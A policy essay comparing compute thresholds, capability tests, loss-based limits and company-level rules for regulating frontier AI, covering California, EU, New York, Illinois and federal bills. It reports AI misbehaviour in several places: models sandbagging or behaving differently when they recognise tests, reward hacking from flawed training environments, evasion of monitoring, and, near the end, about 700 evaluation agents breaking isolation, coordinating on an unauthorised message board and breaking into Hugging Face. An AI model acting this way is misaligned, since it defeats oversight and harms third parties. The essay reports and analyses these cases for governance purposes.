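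Compute has practical advantages as a legal threshold. A developer can estimate it before spending money on training, while tests of ability require a model to test. It also rises with cost, so universities and small companies are mostly exempt without a separate provision.

Heim and Koessler also argue that a compute threshold is hard to evade, because a developer who trains with less compute will generally get a worse model. This is true at any given moment, and it makes the threshold more like a limit on a gun's magazine capacity than a ban on bayonet mounts, since complying reduces what the product can do. They accept that better methods gradually reduce the compute needed for a given ability, but regard that as ordinary progress, not evasion.

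*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025), by Pistillo and colleagues, also recommends compute as a trigger for further scrutiny and warns against using it alone. After the veto, Newsom commissioned advice from a group of experts. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), notes that most risks vary continuously, while any threshold divides models into two groups.

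Some advocates want to use compute thresholds for much more than choosing which models to inspect. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes thresholds at which developers would have to pause, arguing that tests of dangerous abilities can miss kinds of failure nobody has thought of. This is a fair criticism of testing, but a pause makes errors in the compute proxy much more harmful, because it would stop developers from training a harmless high-compute model that would otherwise only be inspected.

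A compute threshold used as a filter should err on the low side, especially when the first consequence of crossing it is only a notification. If the filter selects too many models, testing can clear the harmless ones, but a dangerous model it misses won't be tested, and the mistake may go unnoticed. The EU's threshold fits this reasoning better than the American 10²⁶ because it is lower and developers can argue for an exception.

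### Hooker's critique

The best-known criticism of these laws is Sara Hooker's 2024 paper *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, so a fixed threshold will soon cover the wrong models.

In one example, Hooker compared two open-weight models. Falcon 180B, released in 2023, has 180 billion parameters and trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. Llama 3 8B, released in 2024, has eight billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, and it performed better. By the standard formula, training Falcon took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, and training Llama took about 7 × 10²³, less than a fifth as many. Hooker attributed such results to better data, distillation and techniques applied after pretraining. She recommended thresholds that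 change as the field does, and an index that combines compute with other measures of risk.

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker raised relevant challenges but misrepresented how the laws use compute thresholds. In Biden's order and the EU's Act, crossing a threshold mostly led to reporting and testing, though critics often write as if it classified a model as dangerous. Heim and Koessler also expected the relationship between compute and risk to shift gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust.

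The first reply addresses overbreadth, but not the problem of models like Llama 3 8B, which a high compute threshold never selects. Neither Falcon nor Llama was close to posing a catastrophic risk, so in 2024 this problem was a concern about future models. Whether regulators have time to adjust depends on how fast the relationship between compute and capability changes, and there is now better evidence on that.

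Later critics have mostly accepted compute as a basis for rules but objected to fixed thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance* notes that the thresholds have not changed while the compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. *Beyond Training* concludes that thresholds remain useful for pre-screening models but cannot govern what happens after training.

### Claude models below California's threshold

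The most informative test so far of laws based on training compute came from Anthropic on 4 December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of capability, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan, whose 2020 work helped make compute the standard measure, attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms.

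*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a clarification that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning and other stages after pretraining. The figure would have been less striking if it covered pretraining alone. Vladimir Nesov replied there that "most" allows for the possibility that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more.

A Claude model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations is not a "frontier model" under SB 53, even if it was the most capable model in the world when it came out, so the law would not require Anthropic to publish a transparency report for it. Anthropic publishes detailed reports on its models anyway, but a less careful developer with an equally efficient model could release it without one. Anthropic may still be a frontier developer because of another model above the threshold, but its duties would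 then cover only that model.

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations works better. A model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations falls a fifth short of California's threshold but is at eight times the EU's. Kaplan did not give figures for individual models, so some of them could also be below 10²⁵, but only if they were trained with less than a tenth of the compute that SB 53's drafters assumed.

Forecasters had mostly worried about the opposite problem, that too many models would qualify. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimated that 103 to 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10²⁶. Epoch AI similarly warned that regulators would have to cope with a large number of qualifying models or keep raising the threshold.

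Those forecasts could still come true, since other developers may use more compute than Anthropic and two years remain. But Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. Forecasters depend on such estimates because few companies publish the real figures. If estimates for other companies are also too high, fewer models have crossed the thresholds than forecasters believed.

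The disclosure also weakens Heim and Koessler's 2024 view that the exact method of counting compute was not critical. They reasoned that compute was growing about fourfold a year, so a small error would soon stop mattering. But if several important models are just under 10²⁶, a 20 percent disagreement about what to count could determine whether the law applies to them.

### How quickly efficiency erodes a threshold

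*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year. Most AI tests become too easy within a few years, which makes it hard to compare old models with new ones. To measure capability over time, the researchers placed models and tests on a single scale, using models that had taken some of the same tests to link the rest.

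At that rate, the compute needed to match a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would fall like this:

| Time from now | Operations needed | Above the EU's 10²⁵? | Above California's 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10²⁶ | Yes | At the threshold |
| One year | 10²⁶ ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Two years | 10²⁶ ÷ 36 ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

Growth in training compute covers the tenfold gap between the two thresholds in about 15 months. An earlier estimate of that growth, closer to threefold a year, would make it about two years, which is still a short time for a legislature.

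The number of chips needed falls in the same proportion. Training with 10²⁶ operations in 100 days takes roughly 29,000 Nvidia H100s running at 40 percent of full speed. Training with 10²⁵ takes about 2,900, far fewer than smugglers have brought into China, even by low estimates. BackslashN draws the same lesson for proposed international agreements to monitor large computing clusters, because developers might soon do dangerous work on clusters too small to monitor.

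The sixfold figure is an average over many models and tests, and it may not hold for the abilities that worry legislators. A student model that matches its teacher on school mathematics might do much worse on virology. The figure is also an estimate of how little compute developers need to repeat what someone has already done, which is easier than doing it first.

More efficient training is not always a reason to lower the threshold. The leading developers use the same improvements and can also use more compute, so the most capable models may pull further ahead. If a law is meant to cover whichever models are the most advanced, the threshold should rise or fall with them. If it is meant to cover any model that could help make a pathogen, the threshold has to fall as that ability takes less compute, and the law will eventually apply to a great many developers. Heim and Koessler list reasons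 to move the threshold in either direction. It might be raised, for example, if research showed that models above the present threshold are safer than regulators feared, or if society got better at defending itself.

Kumar and Manning examined a threshold that would move automatically to cover every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run so far. They forecast that it would apply to about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, a manageable number for a regulator. However, one company's enormous training run could exempt its competitors' models overnight, even though those models would be no safer. Developers would also need to know the size of a rival's largest run, which companies usually keep secret.

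### Changing the number

The European Commission can change the EU's threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. *Toward a Global Regime* approves of this because the change does not need a full vote of the European Parliament. The Commission can also add other benchmarks. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* still gave the threshold as 10²⁵.

California made its compute threshold harder to change. SB 1047 would have had a state agency update the definition every year. An early version of SB 53 gave the attorney general a similar power, but the Assembly removed it. The Department of Technology may now only recommend changes, which legislators must pass a bill to adopt. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027. The department accepted public comments until June 2026, six months before Kaplan's disclosure.

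The law also tells the department to consider whether developers can find out early if the law covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. All three criteria favour compute over tests of ability. But the department must also make sure that the definition applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", and a threshold that misses some of Anthropic's best models does not do that.

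State officials were already planning a stronger law. In November 2026, the Governor of California announced recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, with independent testing during training as well as before release (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Read literally, "all" would include companies whose models are below any compute threshold. The recommendations also include the power to order an emergency shutdown and to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the legislature from January to carry out the recommendations.

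On 7 December, Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would rewrite SB 53 and lower its threshold to 10²⁵, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a detailed commentary that supports the bill. The bill appeared three days after Kaplan's disclosure, so its drafters had probably chosen the number already. The change would bring California into line with the EU and cover the 200-billion-parameter model in the example above. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, though, developers will be able to match today's 10²⁶ models with fewer than 10²⁵ operations by about spring 2028.

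## Rules based on measured capability

The alternative to counting operations is to test the finished model. Under a capability threshold, someone names a dangerous ability in advance, testers find out whether a model has it, and a positive result triggers a duty, such as tighter security or a delay before release. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the industry group Frontier Model Forum, describes how some developers have written such thresholds into their own safety policies. Setting the threshold beforehand matters because a company that has just spent heavily on a model has a strong incentive to decide that a worrying result is acceptable.

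### How a test result leads to a duty

In 2025, Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, listed dangerous abilities that included significantly helping someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon. To test Claude Opus 4 for this ability, Anthropic asked two groups to write a plan for acquiring such a weapon. One group had only the internet, and the other could also use the model with its safeguards removed. The second group's plans scored about 2.5 times as high. Anthropic was not sure that the model had crossed the threshold but could no longer rule it out, so it released the model with stricter filters and better protection against theft of its parameters. The company has since revised the policy but still tests under it. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that its November 2026 tests covered biological threats.

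Making a weapon takes much more than a written plan. Frontier Model Forum describes a more realistic test, in which novices carry out a simulation of the key steps, some with a model and some without. The research group Active Site ran such a trial in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. Four of the 77 novices with language models completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet, so the models made no measurable difference to completion.

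Both results could be right, since the models of 2025 may have been better at helping people plan than at helping them work with cells and pipettes. But a law based on the first test might have covered those models, while one based on the second probably would not have. We can't infer much from either trial about the far stronger models of late 2026.

### Capability tests in existing law

The EU's AI Act already contains a capability test. It classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if the model has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. The European Commission can apply this classification to a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

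The Commission has to consider the seven criteria listed in Annex XIII of the Act. They include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, results on benchmarks, and the number of users. The Act also presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market once 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to it. A model's popularity affects how many people a flaw would harm, although it is not a capability.

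American state laws also name dangerous abilities, but use them differently. California's SB 53 is concerned with models that give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, that commit cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or that escape their developer's or user's control. Large developers must publish the thresholds they use to decide whether a model has such abilities.

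Whether the state laws apply depends on training compute, not on any of these abilities. Even for models above the threshold, the company chooses the tests and decides what counts as failing.

### Definitions that move with the technology

California came close to adopting a capability trigger in 2024. The version of SB 1047 that the state Senate passed that May covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected" to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in 2024. This second clause would almost certainly have covered the leading Claude models of 2026 that were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

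The clause would also have been hard to apply at first. As Maldonado writes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model to pass 10²⁶ operations, so a developer in mid-2024 would have had to guess how well such a model would perform. After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced the clause with a minimum training cost of $100 million. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that this reversed the clause's effect. The capability test would have extended the law to efficient models, while the cost requirement exempted models that were cheap to train.

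Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a new definition based on the capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk, consult companies about it and update it regularly. A bipartisan draft bill in the House would instead copy the states' compute threshold.

Vagueness is the main legal problem with such definitions. If a company can't tell whether a law covers its model, it may spend money complying unnecessarily, or fail to comply by mistake and face a penalty. American courts can also strike down a law that imposes penalties without giving people fair notice of what it requires. The phrase "capable of significantly assisting a novice" might be clear enough for a model that fails every biology test, but most disputes would be about models that pass some of them.

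A legislature could describe the danger in general terms and have an agency specify the tests. President Biden's 2023 executive order worked this way. It described models that could make weapons of mass destruction easier for non-experts to build, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception, and told the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions. The order's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations applied only until the department did so.

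This arrangement has become riskier for federal agencies. *Legal Considerations* notes that the Supreme Court has ended *Chevron* deference, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency also needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. An agency that stretched an old definition to cover a new kind of model could lose in court, as the federal firearms bureau did over bump stocks. Congress could reduce that risk by giving the agency explicit power to change the tests.

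### Pachocki's proposal for limits based on loss

In late 2026 the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed publicly about which measurement to use. They were discussing voluntary limits on their own companies, but a legislature would face the same choice.

The exchange began on 22 November, when Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) for a shared metric based on how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its pretraining loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. If a model always gave the right token a probability of one half, its loss would be about 0.69 and its perplexity would be 2, meaning that it was as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

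Under Pachocki's proposal, as Kaplan summarises it, each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a certain milestone. Loss is useful for this purpose partly because developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Pachocki argued that loss also reflects a broad range of abilities in one number and doesn't reach a ceiling as ordinary tests do.

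OpenAI published loss figures for 13 of its models, measured on code from its own codebase that it had held back from training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the disclosure but objected that loss leaves out at least half of what matters because it covers only pretraining. Companies also use different test data and divide text into tokens differently, so their figures are not comparable. A regulator could solve part of this problem by testing every model on the same secret text.

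### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss figures and a comparison between loss and capability. To measure capability, Kaplan used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index builds on the single scale for models and tests that Ho and colleagues developed. In its basic form, the statistical method behind it, item response theory, assumes that

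expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a test should get half marks. Fitting this equation to many results produces a value of C for each model.

机器之心 reports the figures behind Kaplan's main objection:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
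|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The losses of the OpenAI and Claude models are on different scales, so they can only be compared within one company. OpenAI's o3 had almost the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 22 points higher, mainly because of reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was more capable. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

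This is a strong argument against using loss alone. It is less decisive against Pachocki's actual proposal, which also included other measurements.

Kaplan also objects that a developer could easily make its loss look worse. It might change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, or add a second training objective, and still have an equally good model after reinforcement learning. Customers do not pay for low loss, but to look weak on a capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about it. A limit on loss would therefore have the same weakness as the ban on bayonet mounts.

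Kaplan also warns that such a limit could make training more dangerous, because companies would probably turn to smaller pretrained models and much heavier reinforcement learning. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a scoring mistake in even one can teach a model to chase high scores in unintended ways. In Anthropic's automated audits, the models with larger, stronger pretraining showed less misaligned behaviour. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67, where lower is better.

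Kaplan acknowledges that four models from one company are thin evidence. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to detect that it was being tested, so its good score may partly reflect that. Stronger pretraining also carries a risk. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for human monitors to read. Kaplan argues that the AI models used as monitors will improve too. That seems plausible, but it is a prediction, and it depends on the monitors keeping pace with the models they monitor.

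The two measures also show different rates of recent progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. Capability indices have not accelerated in the same way. On 5 December, researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, suggested as an explanation that models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) stresses that this is still a hypothesis. Until researchers understand the discrepancy, nobody can confidently convert a limit on loss into a limit on capability.

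Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning. Companies would combine it with a capability index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, which Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to allow. This combination would be much harder to evade than a single number, but officials would have to decide what to do when the measures conflicted.

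### What tests can establish

A capability threshold could quickly become outdated. METR's latest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models now reach up to 27 hours. If a law imposed duties at 100 hours, the best public models would reach that threshold in about seven months at this rate.

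The 27-hour figure applies to tasks whose answers testers can check. The models did worse where success depended on judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An earlier study described in METR's *Notes* found that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed automatic tests. A rule based only on checkable tasks could therefore overstate what a model can do in practice.

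Results also depend on how hard the testers try. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* made separate forecasts for low and high effort, because better tools, better instructions and more computing per answer can raise a model's score. Even Kaplan's comparison has this problem, since Anthropic tested Claude with its best internal settings and OpenAI's models with public ones. A legal test would have to specify a budget and a set of tools. If testers spend $100 on an attack that a criminal gang would spend $100,000 on, they may wrongly clear the model.

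Another weakness of a capability index as a legal measure is that its units are partly a matter of convention. *General capability and capabilities generally* compares such an index to IQ, where a rise from 115 to 130 is not necessarily the same gain in intelligence as a rise from 85 to 100. A rule requiring a new safety review after every ten-point increase could therefore be strict at one end of the scale and lax at the other.

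Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. METR's researchers examined 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends) and 36 tests of capability, and found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because something about the setting looked fake. If a model had reason to do badly on purpose, this ability would make it harder for an inspector to trust a reassuring result, though the finding does not prove that the models hide dangerous abilities.

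Tests are also becoming too easy. In January 2026, *Time Horizon 1.1* reported that METR's collection of test tasks contained relatively few that the latest models could not do. METR has since added harder ones. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on LessWrong, explains that company safety policies justify releasing a model partly by showing that its abilities stop short of some limit. If a model passes every available test, testers can no longer show where its abilities end. Regulators would then have to treat the model as dangerous or allow its release, without proof either way.

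Finally, capability results arrive late because a full test needs a finished model. Outsiders also may not see the evidence behind the results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that, because METR has limited capacity, it may measure a model some time after release or not at all. By the time results appear, the company may have used the model internally for months. In November, Anthropic had an unreleased model that scored 186.3 on its index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best public model. A law that required tests only before public release would not cover internal use of the stronger model.

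Independent access does not fully solve this. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the redacted details could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason to keep them from the public, but it is a weaker reason to keep them from a regulator with a duty of confidentiality.

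### Fable and Mythos

Even a perfect capability test would not settle who should be able to use a model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the two products use the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

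Anthropic introduced this arrangement in June. When someone asked Fable 5 about certain topics, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, and that the safeguards sometimes caught harmless requests. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, in collaboration with the US government.

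A law based only on capability would treat Fable and Mythos identically. Biden's order deliberately took this approach, and its definition covered a dangerous model even if the company supplied it with safeguards against misuse. This is reasonable because users sometimes get around safeguards, and a thief who steals the parameters can remove them. But if safeguards make no difference to a company's duties, the law gives it little reason to develop them. A better rule would require testing and theft protection for the model that Fable and Mythos share, and set separate conditions for each way of giving people access.

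### Open-weight models

Those access conditions work only while the company runs the model on its own computers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further to remove its refusals, and the developer cannot redirect dangerous questions to a weaker model. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, and many of the strongest come from Chinese developers, whom an American state can hardly inspect.

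A national rule can still give defenders time to prepare. Suppose open models trail closed ones by six months, and a new closed model is exceptionally good at finding software flaws. If the law restricts access to approved defenders, they have about six months to fix the worst flaws before criminals can run a comparable model. The same delay is less useful in biology, because developing, testing and distributing a new vaccine usually takes longer. A rule can also help with dangers inside the company, such as a model that evades its developer's monitoring, regardless of what competitors have published.

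The gap also creates a problem for legal definitions that cover only the most advanced models. By the time an open-weight model matches today's Mythos, it may no longer count as one of them, and the law would then exempt it even though anyone could use the dangerous ability without safeguards. A definition based on the ability would still cover the model, but the duty would have to apply before the developer published the weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards.

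## Rules that attach to the developer

Regulating the company instead of the model is one way to cover models that the company uses only internally. Banking law often works this way. A large bank has to manage its risks all year round, whatever new products it offers.

### The Carnegie proposal

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for rules that attach to the largest AI developers in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. They begin with the weaknesses of rules triggered by a model's properties. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, became more capable mainly by reasoning for longer before it answered. The much smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding but almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Ball and Ramakrishnan expected training compute to become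 a steadily worse proxy for capability. Kaplan's disclosure about the Claude models of 2026 supports that expectation.

They also doubt that legislators can define training compute clearly. Someone would have to decide whether failed training runs count and how to treat a model that keeps learning after release. If a model above the threshold invents a more efficient design, a second model built on that design might need far less compute, and legislators would have to decide whether to cover it too. Two states could settle these questions differently, so the same model might be covered in one and not in the other.

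A trigger based on dangerous abilities also gives companies a reason not to look for those abilities, if finding one brings new duties. A law could require companies to look, but it would then need some other way to decide which ones must do so.

Some dangers do not come from any single model. A spy might steal a secret training method, or an employee might sabotage the systems that keep models under control. A company might also have a very capable agent with little knowledge of pathogens and a weaker model with extensive knowledge of them. Each could pass its own safety test, but using them together would be dangerous.

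Ball and Ramakrishnan think rules on use are unsuitable for these risks, because a customer can seldom detect that a model is deceptive and may be harmed by it. They also consider such rules burdensome, and give the example of HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that affect people's access to jobs, loans and other services. They argue that a small business advertising a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. But they also say the bill exempted small businesses, so the example applies only to larger employers. The example is also an argument against a loose definition of "decision", which a legislature could tighten.

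They would instead cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative. They expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates than a technical one, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models. They estimate that the United States has five to ten such companies.

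The paper describes several duties that might follow, without choosing among them. At a minimum, companies would have to disclose their riskiest activities and any dangerous abilities they discover. A stricter law might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or outside auditors for the riskiest decisions. The strictest version would resemble nuclear regulation, with licences and constant inspection.

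Regulating the company also avoids having to define a "new" model. Developers adjust their models all the time, so a law that requires a report on each new model has to specify how much change makes a model new. A law that instead requires a company to report at regular intervals on everything it is training, storing or using doesn't need that definition.

### Revenue thresholds and audits in state law

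California's SB 53 goes part of the way towards this proposal. It defines a large frontier developer as one with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. An earlier version set the figure at $100 million, according to the California Assembly. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, explain that most of the duties apply only if the company exceeds the $500 million threshold and the model exceeds the compute threshold.

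The revenue threshold exempts small developers. It does not identify dangerous companies, since any big supermarket chain exceeds it. The compute threshold still determines who is a frontier developer, so a company with $50 billion in revenue would not be covered if all its models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

New York's RAISE Act now also uses a threshold of $500 million in revenue. The version the legislature passed in 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Spending on compute is closer than revenue to the activity that worries legislators. A start-up that had raised $5 billion, spent most of it on training and sold nothing would exceed the old threshold but not the new one.

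SB 53's duties are closer to the Carnegie proposal than its trigger is. The law requires large developers to have a safety framework and assess risks regularly. Both must cover models used only by the developer's own staff, including the risk that a model gets around internal oversight. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for whistleblowers, which protects the public whichever model an employee is worried about.

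The company writes its own framework and is legally required to follow it, which gives a cautious company a reason to promise as little as possible. The state also has to rely on the company's account of its own behaviour, because legislators removed a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, the kind of requirement that California dropped. The audits start in 2028. An auditor who can question staff and inspect records may notice that a company isn't following its framework, which someone who only reads the published framework could not. But an audit of compliance does not show whether the framework is adequate.

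### The federal bills of 2026

The main federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), treats compliance and adequacy separately. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in July. It has three tiers, and a company in a higher tier must also meet the duties of the lower ones.

| Tier | What puts a company in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Report on each new model at release; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
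| Large | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Safety framework, yearly compliance audit, registration, reports on internal use |
| Very large | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Ongoing assessment by a licensed evaluator |

The yearly audit checks whether a company follows its own framework, while the licensed evaluator judges whether the precautions are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The evaluator's question is much more useful, but two competent evaluators could easily disagree on the answer.

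Like the state laws, the bill still depends on compute. A new official at the Commerce Department could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. The drafters presumably expected falling costs to bring too many companies under the law. After Kaplan's disclosure, it seems at least as likely that the law will cover too few, and only Congress could then lower the thresholds.

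The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with possible renewal. This emergency power applies to a particular model, although most of the bill's duties fall on the company.

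In exchange, states could no longer impose their own rules on frontier developers about transparency, audits or incident reports for catastrophic risk. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, so the Illinois audits might never begin. States could still regulate the businesses that use AI. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action since the bill was referred to two committees on 23 July, and the bill will expire when the congressional term ends in early January.

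On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would require outside evaluators to assess a developer's practices as well as its models. Anthropic's earlier *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would have identified developers by a combination of compute, computing cost, test results, revenue and research spending.

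The October draft would give the government less power than the FRONTIER Act. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above California's thresholds, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

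In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) objects that evaluators could certify themselves without a licence. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects them to compete by offering cheap and undemanding audits. This is a serious weakness, because the developer chooses and pays the evaluator. Anthropic's draft forbids payment that depends on the result, but an evaluator that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient.

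Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse. He also said Anthropic would rewrite the part of its draft bill that overrides state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, also takes abuse seriously but argues that the government must be able to stop a model first and go to court afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone. The FRONTIER Act's 45-day orders seem a reasonable answer to both concerns.

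### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, about 700 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they coordinated the attack over several days on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised.

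Rules on robots' bodies did not apply to the break-in. A rule on hiring or medical advice would not have applied either, because no customer was using the system. Hacking is a crime, but generally only if a person intended it, and apparently nobody at OpenAI did. General law can still apply to the company. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times.

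Duties that begin at release would not have applied either. SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer deploys a model, and the FRONTIER Act's definition of "deploy" excludes giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation.

Incident reporting comes closer, if the model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. SB 53 counts a loss of control as an incident only if it causes injury or, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's summary, major property damage. The break-in does not seem to have injured anyone. California also requires a report if a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A secret message board might qualify, but OpenAI could dispute how much it increased that risk. The FRONTIER Act would require a report within 72 hours of a loss of control, whether or not it caused harm.

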